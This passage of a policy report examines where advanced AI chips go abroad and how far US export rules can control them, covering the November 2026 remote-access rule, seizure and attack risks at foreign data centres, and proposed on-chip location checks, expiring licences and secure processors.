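The largest foreign projects raise the question of what the host government could do with the chips. In May 2025, the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 agreed to build the first gigawatt, Stargate UAE, for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. In November 2025, the US government approved the sale of chips equivalent to up to 35,000 GB300s each to G42 and Humain, a Saudi state company.

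Measured by total processing performance (TPP), 35,000 GB300s equal about 119,000 H100s. That is more than the 50,000 H100s that could have trained Claude Opus 4 in 90 days, but fewer than the 160,000 that could have trained Grok 4 in the same time. Four GB300s have enough memory for a trillion-weight model, so a government that seized all 35,000 could run more than 8,000 copies. It would need technicians to keep the site working, but the chips would run without Nvidia's permission.

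Seizures of leased goods have happened in other industries. In 2022, after Western sanctions required leasing companies to take back their aircraft from Russia, Russian airlines kept more than 400 of them, worth about $10 billion. They continued to fly many of these planes using parts from other aircraft and indirect suppliers.

A Gulf government would have strong reasons not to follow this example. It would get one generation of chips and probably no more. The world's AI computing power grows about 2.6-fold a year, so after two years the seized chips' share of the total would fall to about 15% of its initial level. The government would also damage its relations with the United States, on which it depends for weapons and protection. Seizure is more plausible after a revolution or at the start of a war, when a government may care less about the next shipment.

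Legal orders are less dramatic and probably more likely. A host government can demand customers' data, require the operator to serve a particular ministry, or insist that its inspectors have access to the site. An American operator could then receive conflicting orders from two governments, and its local employees would face the host's courts. Contracts can specify which country's law applies, but they offer little protection to an employee detained by the police.

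### Physical attack

Data centres are large, fixed and easy to see from above, and they depend on power lines and cooling equipment that are hard to protect. In March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, drones directly hit two of Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Amazon said that a nearby strike also damaged one of its sites in Bahrain. The attacks damaged buildings and cut off power, and water from the fire-fighting systems caused more damage.

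Amazon divides its cloud region in the Emirates into three zones so customers' services can keep running if one fails. The strikes disabled much of two zones. Spreading computing power across several buildings in one small country therefore protects it better against a fire or power cut than against a military campaign. The sites served ordinary cloud customers, and there is no public evidence that AI chips were the target.

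Future attacks on data centres might be meant to stop a rival's AI development. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that states would sabotage a rival's project if they thought it was about to gain a decisive lead in AI. They would start with cyberattacks and could go as far as striking data centres. A large frontier cluster in a third country could therefore draw that country into a conflict between others. An attack is still the least serious failure in this section in terms of AI misuse, because it removes computing power without giving anyone else the use of it.

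### The number of sites, their size and the inspectors

Some of these failures become more likely as the number of sites grows, while others become more serious as the sites get bigger.

| Failure | Effect of more sites | Effect of larger sites |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | More owners and shipments to check | One dishonest owner can divert more chips |
| Renting to prohibited customers | More operators with weak customer checks | Customers can train frontier models |
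| Theft of weights | More copies and more staff with access | Better security is easier to afford |
| Seizure | More governments in a position to seize chips | Each seizure yields more |
| Physical attack | Each attack does less damage | Each site is a more attractive target |

The risk of weight theft depends most clearly on the number of sites, because one successful theft is enough. The risks of seizure and attack depend mainly on the size of the sites. Documented cases suggest that size also matters more for diversion, since two large companies account for about nine-tenths of the known total, but small-scale smuggling is harder to detect and so is probably under-represented.

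Inspection capacity is small for any of these purposes. In early 2025, BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Its officers also need the host government and the company to cooperate. The United States has shared little with Singapore, which learned of the American inquiry into Megaspeed about a year late. The Standard reports that Singapore has also received limited American help in getting information from Super Micro, despite repeated requests.

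More inspectors would help most at large sites. A team that inspects two sites a week can cover about 100 in a year. If a million H100-equivalents were spread over a thousand sites, ten teams could visit each site once a year, and monthly visits would take 120 teams. If the same chips were at ten sites, ten teams would be enough to station one permanently at each. Technology that reports a chip's location might replace some visits.

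A count of installed chips goes out of date as soon as the inspectors leave, and an owner who knows when they are coming can move chips between warehouses. Serial numbers make this harder if the inspectors have a full list from the manufacturer and check every site at about the same time. Even an accurate count cannot identify the customers who use the chips over a network. To identify them, inspectors need the operator's records, and someone must already have checked that the names in them are real.

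## How does the law limit where chips go?

American export law is the main legal limit on where AI chips go. Until recently it dealt almost entirely with deliveries of hardware, so a Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could rent one in Malaysia. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts the largest of these rentals and makes it harder to ship chips to five countries.

### How an export licence works

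The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulates exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Before shipping a controlled item, an exporter has to check what it is, which country it is going to, who will receive it and what they will use it for. Any of these can mean the exporter needs a licence, which permits it to send certain goods to a named recipient, often with conditions. Some shipments qualify for a licence exception, which removes the need to apply.

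BIS publishes the policy it uses to judge licence applications. It normally grants a licence under a "presumption of approval" and refuses one under a "presumption of denial". Under case-by-case review, it may do either.

The strictest controls apply to chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, less than a third of the H100's score. They also apply to chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance density (TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres) is at least 5.92. Servers that contain these chips need a licence whenever the chips would.

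Most AI chips sold abroad never pass through the United States. American law still covers them through the foreign direct product rule, which applies to goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. TSMC uses American equipment to make Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so a shipment from Taiwan to Malaysia can need a licence from the US government. After delivery, the Malaysian owner may need another licence to send the chips to Thailand or sell them to someone else in Malaysia.

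Many American export controls exempt foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out that the November 2026 rule has no such exemption, so a manufacturer can't avoid the rule by putting an American chip in a mostly foreign server.

### The rules from 2022 to early 2026

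The October 2022 rule restricted chip exports to China based partly on the speed of a chip's links to other chips, so Nvidia designed versions for China with slower links. A year later, BIS closed this gap in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains that BIS replaced the link speed test with one based on performance density and extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to stop buyers from routing chips through them. The 2023 rule also covered exports to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China or another D:5 country, so exports to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany also needed a licence.

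In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued a much broader scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a licence for advanced chips everywhere, with exceptions that depended on which of three tiers a country belonged to:

| Tier | Countries | Access to chips |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 18 allies, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom | Almost unrestricted |
| Middle | Most others, including India, Israel, Poland and the UAE | A national cap, with exceptions |
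| Bottom | China, Russia, Iran and other arms-embargoed countries | Almost none |

The cap for most middle-tier countries was 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A company could get more if BIS approved it as a "validated end user", which required security measures and regular reports. According to Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025), one approved company could receive over six times its country's cap. Large American cloud companies could build data centres in many countries with a single authorisation, but they had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and allied countries.

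Small orders did not need a licence under the AI diffusion rule. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes an allowance of 26.9 million TPP (total processing performance) per customer per calendar year, or about 1,700 H100s. The rule also introduced the first export control on the weights of the most advanced closed models.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS kept its older controls and added a warning about renting chips. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) reports that BIS told exporters to watch for cloud companies that trained models for Chinese customers, because the models might be used for military intelligence or weapons programmes. A foreign company that did such work could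 be added to the Entity List. Renting was therefore partly regulated before November 2026, but BIS focused on a few dangerous uses and did not limit the quantity.

The administration then relaxed the rules for direct sales to China. In *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips. The more powerful Blackwell chips stayed under the stricter policy. An applicant has to meet several conditions:

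- Its shipments of a product to China may not exceed 50% of what it ships to American customers, measured by total TPP.
- The exports must not cause shortages or delays for American buyers.
- The Chinese buyer must check its own customers, so that prohibited users can't gain remote access.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they go to China.

The last condition also lets the government collect a 25% tariff, which applies when the chips enter the United States for testing, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026). The 50% limit makes Chinese supply depend on American demand. If American customers bought 400,000 H200s, for example, Chinese customers could get no more than 200,000. The limit will tighten as American buyers switch to newer chips and order fewer H200s.

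### The limit on rented computing power

BIS published the November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), as an interim final rule, so it took effect immediately. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and BIS may then revise the rule. The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, following an executive order, but it covers ordinary AI chips and models.

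The main provision applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to a covered company. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or one of the 22 D:5 countries, which include China. BIS reviews applications case by case.

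The limit is equivalent to just under 758 H100s. The table shows how it applies to four arrangements:

| Data centre | Rented to a covered company | Aggregate TPP | Over the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 H100s | 700 | 11.1 million | No |
| 2,000 H100s | 800 | 12.7 million | Yes |
| Two linked sites with 500 H100s each | 400 at each | 12.7 million | Yes |
| 600 H100s | 400 | 6.3 million | No, but an older rule may apply |

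The first two rows differ only in the number of chips rented, because the limit depends on how much computing power the covered company can use, not on the size of the data centre. The third row shows why BIS included linked data centres: an operator could otherwise avoid the limit by splitting a large order between two buildings. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes linked sites as ones that share resources, balance workloads or copy data between them as a unified whole.

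The arrangement in the last row uses only about half the new limit, but it may break the October 2023 rule on chips "for an entity" based in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that BIS now says this phrase has covered rented computing power since 2023. A covered company that rents 400 of a centre's 600 chips uses two-thirds of its capacity, so the supplier would struggle to argue that the chips were for someone else. That argument would be easier to make about the centre in the first row, where the covered company uses only 35%.

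The limit allows a substantial AI project, such as training a model like DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. A covered company might also rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected operators, or 7,000 in total. It could not easily combine the chips for one training run, because sharing the work between sites could make the sites linked. But it could use them for separate experiments or to serve customers.

The rule also covers indirect access. The limit still applies if an intermediary rents chips and passes the computing power to a covered company, or uses the chips to train a model for the company or supply it with one. According to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*, just taking part in the training can be enough for the limit to apply. The rule therefore bars a Chinese developer from hiring a Singaporean firm to do the whole training run and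 send back the weights.

The rule appears to leave a large gap. It controls exports, re-exports and transfers abroad, so it does not obviously apply when a Chinese company rents chips in a data centre inside the United States.

### Chips that are already abroad

A data centre's owner or operator must get a licence if the centre begins to provide a covered company with more than 12 million TPP, even if it bought the chips years earlier, when it had no Chinese customers. Suppliers must tell buyers about this requirement when they ship chips without a licence.

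Operators that already exceeded the limit when the rule was published have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If they carry on without one, BIS can cut off their future supplies. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) says it is unclear exactly which existing arrangements qualify for the 90-day period. Chips already on their way to a customer on 19 November could be delivered under the old rules if they arrived within 30 days.

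This provision could affect much of the known market. ByteDance, for example, has reportedly used about 36,000 GPUs in Malaysia. Even if those were only as fast as H100s, they would total 570 million TPP, more than 47 times the limit.

### Checking the customer's customers

Under the rule, the supplier has to find out whom the data centre serves, and the data centre has to find out who its customers are and who owns or controls them. If a customer resells computing power, the data centre may also need to know who buys it. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that existing contracts may not give data centre operators the right to ask for this information.

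A supplier can't avoid responsibility by remaining ignorant, because export law treats awareness that a prohibited use is highly probable as knowledge of it. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS expects suppliers to keep records of the data centre's checks. If the centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the supplier has to resolve the doubt before shipping. The law firm Katten advises clients that a supplier who fails to do so is presumed to know that the use is prohibited.

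Suppose Nvidia sells chips to a Taiwanese server maker, which supplies a data centre in Thailand. The centre rents 1,000 H100s to a Singaporean company, and that company rents them to a developer in Beijing. The server maker needs to ask the centre who its customers are, and the centre needs to ask the Singaporean company the same. One false answer can defeat these checks unless somebody compares it with company registers, payments or records of who uses the chips.

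Ownership can be hard to establish, as the Megaspeed case showed. The licence requirement depends on where a company and its ultimate parent are headquartered, but shell companies can hide the parent. Checks on ownership and control may reveal the parent if the data centre operator does more than collect a signed form. Companies do much of the checking because BIS has so few inspectors abroad, but an operator loses business if it looks too closely at a profitable customer.

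### The exemption for recommender systems

Covered companies can still rent more than 12 million TPP for a commercial recommender system, which chooses the products, videos or other content that a user sees. BIS considers such systems less of a threat to national security. The exemption matters a lot to social media and online shopping companies, which use many chips to run these systems.

It applies only to systems that do nothing except make recommendations, and it comes with reporting requirements. A system that generates new content, or includes a model that can, does not qualify. ByteDance could therefore rent thousands of chips in Malaysia to choose videos for TikTok users, but not to run a chatbot on the same terms.

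This distinction will be hard to police because the same chips can do both jobs, and a customer can switch between them without moving any hardware. An operator that sees only how busy the chips are may not know which kind of model is running. It would need records of the software or a technical way to recognise the workload.

### Licences for five more countries

Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion from these countries unusually high. The requirement applies to every final customer in these countries. For example, a supplier needs a licence to send eight H100s to a Malaysian hospital group that has nothing to do with China. The AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed a purchase 200 times as large without a licence.

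Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if BIS receives monthly reports. BIS (2026) has published instructions for these reports and warns that they may change. The exemption favours American cloud companies over local competitors, which have to wait for a decision each time they want chips. It may also make oversight easier, since American companies are fully subject to American courts. But the exemption doesn't remove the limit on renting, so an American company in Malaysia still needs a licence to rent 800 H100s to a Chinese one.

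BIS reviews applications for the five countries case by case and considers how well each country's government controls exports and cooperates with American investigators. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS also threatens import restrictions and tighter chip controls against governments that tolerate evasion.

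The rule also adds checks on manufacturers. A Chinese company that can't buy Nvidia's chips might design its own and order them from a foreign factory under another company's name. Manufacturers and packaging companies must therefore presume that an advanced chip is a controlled AI chip unless they can show it isn't. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the November rule leaves fewer ways to overcome this presumption when the designer lacks the necessary status with BIS. This will also hurt some designers with no link to China, including Israeli ones that BIS has not already approved.

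### The United Arab Emirates

Law firms disagree about whether the November rule introduced a licence requirement for the UAE. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the UAE among the countries newly covered, with an exception for approved entities. Morrison Foerster and Katten list only the other five countries, as does BIS's summary of the rule.

The disagreement probably comes from a change BIS made in July 2026. Until then, the UAE belonged to one of the country groups whose members need licences for advanced chips. BIS (2026) moved it to a more trusted group but kept the licence requirement for AI chips, with exceptions for the UAE government and approved companies. The November rule then removed the worldwide requirement left over from the AI Diffusion Rule and restored the older list of country groups. Since the UAE was no longer in any of those groups, BIS would have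 had to name it separately to keep the July arrangement. Naming it would look like a new requirement in the text but change little in practice.

On either reading, recipients in the UAE need a licence unless they are approved. As Freifeld reported for Reuters in July, the approved companies include the Emirati companies G42 and Core42, and American ones such as Amazon, Apple and xAI. They still have to respect the limit on renting, so G42 would need a licence to give a Chinese developer access to 1,000 H100s.

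The next table shows how the rules apply to someone who wants to buy H200s, assuming that no covered company will rent them:

| Buyer | Does the supplier need a licence? |
|---|---|
| A company in China | Yes, with case-by-case review |
| A Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany | Yes |
| A German company in Germany | No |
| A Malaysian company in Malaysia | Yes |
| An American company in Malaysia | No, but BIS must receive monthly reports |
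| G42 in the UAE | No |
| An unapproved company in the UAE | Yes |

### Does BIS have the power to regulate renting?

In 2009, BIS advised that its powers did not cover cloud services, because the provider does not send the customer any goods, software or technology. It repeated this advice in 2014. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) argues that the new rule appears to claim wider powers, because it regulates both the chips and a service that foreign companies provide.

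BIS calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls". It has long restricted exports based on how the recipient will use them, for example in a weapons programme, and renting computing power to a Chinese company is also a use. Under the regulations, a transfer within a foreign country includes a change in an item's use. On this view, a Malaysian data centre that starts to serve a Chinese developer has transferred its chips, even though they have not moved.

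The strongest evidence against BIS is that it urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would let it control remote access directly. WilmerHale infers from this that BIS thought it needed a new law. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since an agency may seek legislation simply to protect its rules from legal challenge.

BIS's legal case is strongest for new shipments, because it can refuse a licence for chips when the supplier knows how the buyer will use them. Its case is weaker for chips already installed abroad, where the only change may be a new customer. The claim that the 2023 rule already covered renting is weaker still, because companies had formal advice that renting was not an export and the rule did not expressly contradict it. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the new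 rule narrows the old advice considerably without abandoning it.

The rule is hard for a company to challenge because the 2018 Act exempts BIS from most of the ordinary law on judicial review of government agencies. The company might have to argue that BIS exceeded its powers altogether, or challenge the rule in its defence if BIS tries to punish it. Many companies would rather comply than risk losing their supply of American chips.

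The Remote Access Security Act would settle much of the dispute. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026). It was still a bill on 18 November 2026, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027. Supporters would then have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

Support for restricting Chinese access is strong in the House. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the November rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The administration seems more divided. BIS (2026) announced that the rule was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale read this unusual statement as a sign of disagreement over whether to issue the rule.

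### Other governments' controls

American enforcement depends on other governments for access to sites, company records and suspects. The Netherlands and Japan have their own controls on exports of the equipment needed to make advanced chips, which limit what Chinese factories can produce. These controls apply earlier in the supply chain and do not affect where a finished Nvidia chip goes.

Malaysia has moved towards tighter supervision under American pressure. Since July 2025, it has required a permit to export American AI chips or move them through the country. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would also have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Officials could compare the two figures. An H100 server with eight chips draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so a centre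 that reported 8,000 H100s but never used more than 2 megawatts would have to explain why. The chips might be idle, still in their boxes, or out of the country. Officials could not tell from these figures who rents the chips.

Singapore's investigations have relied on laws against fraud and false declarations. These laws apply when a buyer lies about where servers are going, but may not cover a buyer who tells the truth and breaks only an American rule.

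China restricts purchases of American chips because its government wants companies to buy Chinese ones and worries about depending on American suppliers. In September 2025, its internet regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. An American licence therefore doesn't guarantee a sale. Such limits could also make renting Nvidia's chips abroad more attractive to Chinese developers, since it doesn't require importing them.

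## Can a chip be checked or restricted after delivery?

A licence decision depends on what the buyer says before delivery, and BIS has too few inspectors to check later whether it was true. In December 2026, Jensen Huang conceded to a Senate committee that computers with Nvidia chips had been smuggled into China, and blamed "our customers' customers' customer" (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). Chips can provide some of the missing evidence. Nvidia already sells chips that can report roughly where they are, but most ways of controlling what a chip does after delivery are still research proposals.

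### Measuring distance by delay

The leading method for checking where a chip is uses trusted servers at known locations, called landmarks. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) explains that satellite positioning would not work because the signals often can't get through a data centre's walls and are easy to fake.

A landmark sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key held in its hardware and sends back the result. The landmark checks that the signature belongs to that chip and measures how long the reply took. Since the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the reply in advance. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on the chip's distance:

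maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time / 2

Light travels about 300 km per millisecond. If a chip's reply arrives 10 milliseconds after a server sends a request, the chip is within 1,500 km of the server, because the signal has to travel both ways. Light in optical fibre is about a third slower, so the limit would be 1,000 km if the signal went by fibre all the way, but only the 1,500 km limit is certain. The chip is usually closer than either figure, because cables don't run straight and network equipment adds delay.

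How useful the limit is depends on geography. Kuala Lumpur is about 1,900 km from Hainan, China, so a chip that replies to a landmark in Kuala Lumpur within 12 milliseconds cannot be in mainland China. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so ruling out mainland China from a landmark there would require a reply within 0.9 milliseconds, which leaves the chip very little time to compute a signature. Using several landmarks can narrow the area further.

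Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites IAPS estimates that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The higher figure is 0.5% of the value of the servers in the Super Micro case. The necessary chip firmware update might cost less than $1 million and take as little as six months. Researchers have demonstrated the method on H100s.

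A valid reply proves that the holder of the chip's key was within the calculated distance at that moment. It does not show which building the chip is in, who is using it or what for. The GPUs that ByteDance reportedly used in Malaysia would pass every check, because they never left the country.

A missing reply is even weaker evidence, since the chip may be broken, disconnected or still in its box. Suppose that 1% of a million chips stop replying in a month for such reasons, and that smugglers have taken another 5,000. Investigators would then have 15,000 missing replies to explain, 10,000 of them unrelated to smuggling. If they had only a few inspectors, starting with buyers whose chips all stopped replying at the same time would still be better than visiting sites at random.

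### Nvidia's tracking software

TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* (2025) reported in December that Nvidia had privately demonstrated optional software that estimates a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. The software would work first on Blackwell chips, and Nvidia was exploring support for older ones, including the H100's generation. The product, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available for free in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026).

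Nvidia then began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol if they want official partner status, which brings preferred access to chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia extended the requirement to all neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) based outside the United States. It also promised physical inspections after delivery but has not announced any penalties, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

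The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Even if these were all GB300s, 100,000 of them would be less than 2% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The software also relies on customers to install it and keep it running. Nvidia can threaten to withhold future chips from customers who refuse, but Megaspeed kept receiving chips through other suppliers after Nvidia stopped selling to it.

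### Licences that expire

A stronger control would make a chip slow down or stop working unless its owner kept renewing a digital licence. The chip would accept a licence only if an authorised body had signed it for that particular chip. Each licence would state how long the chip could run or how much computation it could do. The body could refuse to renew the licence if the chip failed a location check or a government seized it.

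The protection depends on how long each licence lasts. The United States approved 35,000 GB300s for one Gulf company. If a host government seized that many just after a 30-day renewal, the chips could do another 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% of their peak speed on 16-bit numbers, about 60% of the estimate for training Claude Opus 4. With a seven-day licence, they could do 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the amount used to train GPT-4. Even shorter licences would further limit how much computing could be done after a seizure, but a fault in the licensing service would stop honest customers' chips sooner.

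Software companies have long sold licences that expire, but such a licence is hard to enforce on a chip that somebody else owns. Nvidia says that its chips contain no remote shut-off function, so manufacturers would have to add one. A firmware update might add it to chips already sold, but their owners would have no reason to install an update that only restricts them, so in practice this control is limited to future chips.

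### Limits on linking chips

Chips that train a large model together have to exchange far more data than chips that serve text to users. Scher and Thiergart therefore consider limits on how much data can pass in and out of a group of chips promising. Their example is a group of 128 chips with fast links to each other but a very slow connection to everything else.

In a simple form of training, groups of chips share their adjustments to all the weights after every step. For a trillion weights at two bytes each, that is 2,000 GB, which would take about 4.4 hours to send over an outside connection of one gigabit per second. Over 10,000 steps, the transfers alone would take about five years. By contrast, 128 GB300s running 57.5 coding agents each, at 30 tokens a second per agent, would produce about 220,000 tokens a second. At roughly four bytes per token, that would use less than 1% of the same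 connection.

A group of 128 H100s cut off in this way could do about 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP in 90 days, a tenth of what it took to train DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. But it could run eight copies of a trillion-parameter model, so the limit would do little to prevent misuse of open-weight models.

Scher and Thiergart think that minor changes to existing equipment would be enough, and inspectors would not need to see any code. The method could work on chips already sold, as long as inspectors could enter the data centre and monitor its connections. It will become less effective as developers find ways to train models with less communication, so the permitted connection speed would have to fall over time.

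### Checking what the chips have computed

An operator could also account for the work its chips have done. In Scher and Thiergart's scheme, the data centre records every job, and inspectors repeat a sample of the jobs to check that the results match. If 1% of the records are false and inspectors repeat 300 jobs at random, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. Inspectors then add up the hours that the records leave unexplained and check whether they would be enough for a prohibited training run.

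The same percentage of unaccounted chip time matters much more at a large site. If an operator with 1,000 H100s accounts for 95% of the chips' time, the remaining 5% is enough for only 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP in 90 days. With 100,000 H100s, it is enough for 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or three-quarters of the compute used to train GPT-4.

Such accounts could cover chips already in use, but inspectors need a site where they can repeat the jobs. Operators must trust that the site won't leak their code and data, and inspectors must trust the results. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order" for rival states, and in 2024 they expected most verification methods to need years of development.

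A cloud company can make a rougher check without reading its customers' data, by looking at how many chips a customer rents, how much power they draw and how much data passes between them. A big training run tends to keep thousands of chips busy for weeks, with regular bursts of traffic, while a service for the public is busier at some hours than others. Software can be trained to tell these patterns apart, without any change to the chips.

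Monitoring chips' power use and data traffic could help an operator notice when a Chinese customer exempt from the November 2026 limit switches from recommending videos to training a chatbot. Scher and Thiergart expect such changes to be difficult to identify if a state is trying to disguise its work. Identifying them is more feasible if inspectors can temporarily see the code, because they then have correctly labelled examples for comparison. However, power use and traffic can't show whether a model is designing medicines or planning cyberattacks.

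### Secure processors attached to the chip

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) would combine several of these controls in one device. A secure processor next to the AI chip could save snapshots of the AI chip's memory, compare them with the job the owner declared, and decide which other chips the AI chip may connect to. A sealed enclosure would destroy the chip if it detected tampering. The design is flexible because the parties to an agreement could update the rules without replacing the hardware.

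Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. There still seems to be no commercial version. Aarne and Petrie think existing security components could serve as a temporary standard, but expect them to fall short in the long run. Manufacturers designed them for less important commercial uses and hurried to release their chips, and buyers usually can't judge how secure a chip is.

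Aarne and Petrie would prefer an open design that experts from many countries can examine. If two groups of states could not agree on one, each could supply its own secure processor, and the device would lock unless both processors gave the same output. Inspectors would also have to watch the factories. Testing one in every 1,000 devices would give them a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices, and a 95% chance with a batch of 3,000.

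### When the owner is the adversary

Every control inside a chip has to withstand an owner who may want to defeat it, and who has the hardware in hand, as much time as they like and no outsider watching. In the TEE.fail attack, researchers extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD processors with cheap equipment. AI Frontiers quotes James Petrie, a chip security specialist, as saying that the key in Nvidia's chips is very small and difficult to remove. The article adds that this may not deter a determined attacker with highly specialised tools.

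How secure a control must be depends on its purpose. If each chip has its own key, a smuggler has to defeat the protection on every chip. If that cost $20,000 for a GB300 worth about $45,000, much of the smuggling would become unprofitable, while a cost of $500 would hardly affect it. A flaw shared by every chip of the same type could bring the cost per chip close to zero. Controls that protect model weights must be much more secure, because a thief might need to compromise only one device, as Aarne and Petrie point out.

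There seems to be no reliable public estimate of what defeating these protections on current AI chips would cost. Until there is one, inspections are a safer basis for decisions about large clusters. Scher and Thiergart note that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready.

### The objection to remote shut-off

In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible security risks in the H20, a slower chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator wanted to know whether tracking or shut-off functions could give the United States a way into Chinese systems. Nvidia replied that its chips had no "kill switches" or backdoors and should not have them. It argued that hackers could exploit any built-in way to disable a chip, and that customers would stop trusting American technology.

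Supporters of location checks point out that people accept phones that can report their location and be disabled by their owners if stolen. Nvidia replies that a phone's owner controls those functions, whereas a government or manufacturer would control a chip's shut-off.

The objection is strong against expiring licences, because anyone who obtained the signing key, or took over the body that held it, could disable chips in many countries at once, including those that hospitals depend on. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge a similar danger, that one group of states could exploit a deliberate flaw in a licensing system to restrict another's chips. The objection is weak against location checks, because a chip can respond to a landmark server without giving anyone the power to disable it. Nvidia's commercial worry applies to both, since some foreign buyers may prefer a Huawei chip to an American one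 that reports its position. At present, however, Huawei's chips are worse, and the company can't make many.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require some form of checking. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster introduced a House version. The original Senate bill required location verification on the chips themselves within 180 days.

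In June, Huizenga (2026) offered a looser text, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for every AI chip sent abroad for use in a data centre. The mechanism could be a signal-delay check, a regular audit, or a regular statement from an American company that it still controls all its chips. An American cloud company could therefore comply without any technical check of where its chips are.

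The June text does not direct the department to require shut-off functions, geofencing (which stops a chip working outside a permitted area) or changes to hardware. The department could keep a register of every exported chip's location and user, and could demand a report whenever a check failed. It would also have to study stronger mechanisms, including the cost of defeating them on a large scale. It could waive the requirements if they overburdened American companies competing with foreign chipmakers.

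The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the version approved in committee would cost BIS $12 million up to 2031 and require ten more employees. Ten is very few people to follow up on failed checks around the world.

The Chip Security Act has support from both parties. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, backed the chip controls in the Senate's annual defence bill, which included the Act. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the administration had discussed the measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them.

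Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to put the Act into the final defence bill. Congress, which has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, still had to publish and pass this one. Eastland's sources said the chip measures had undergone few changes.

The main opposition came from industry. In July 2025, groups including the Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a review of their technical feasibility before any legislation. Nvidia and others also said tracking was untested and might not be possible. That argument is much weaker now that Nvidia requires its customers to use a tracking system.

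### What an exporter could approve

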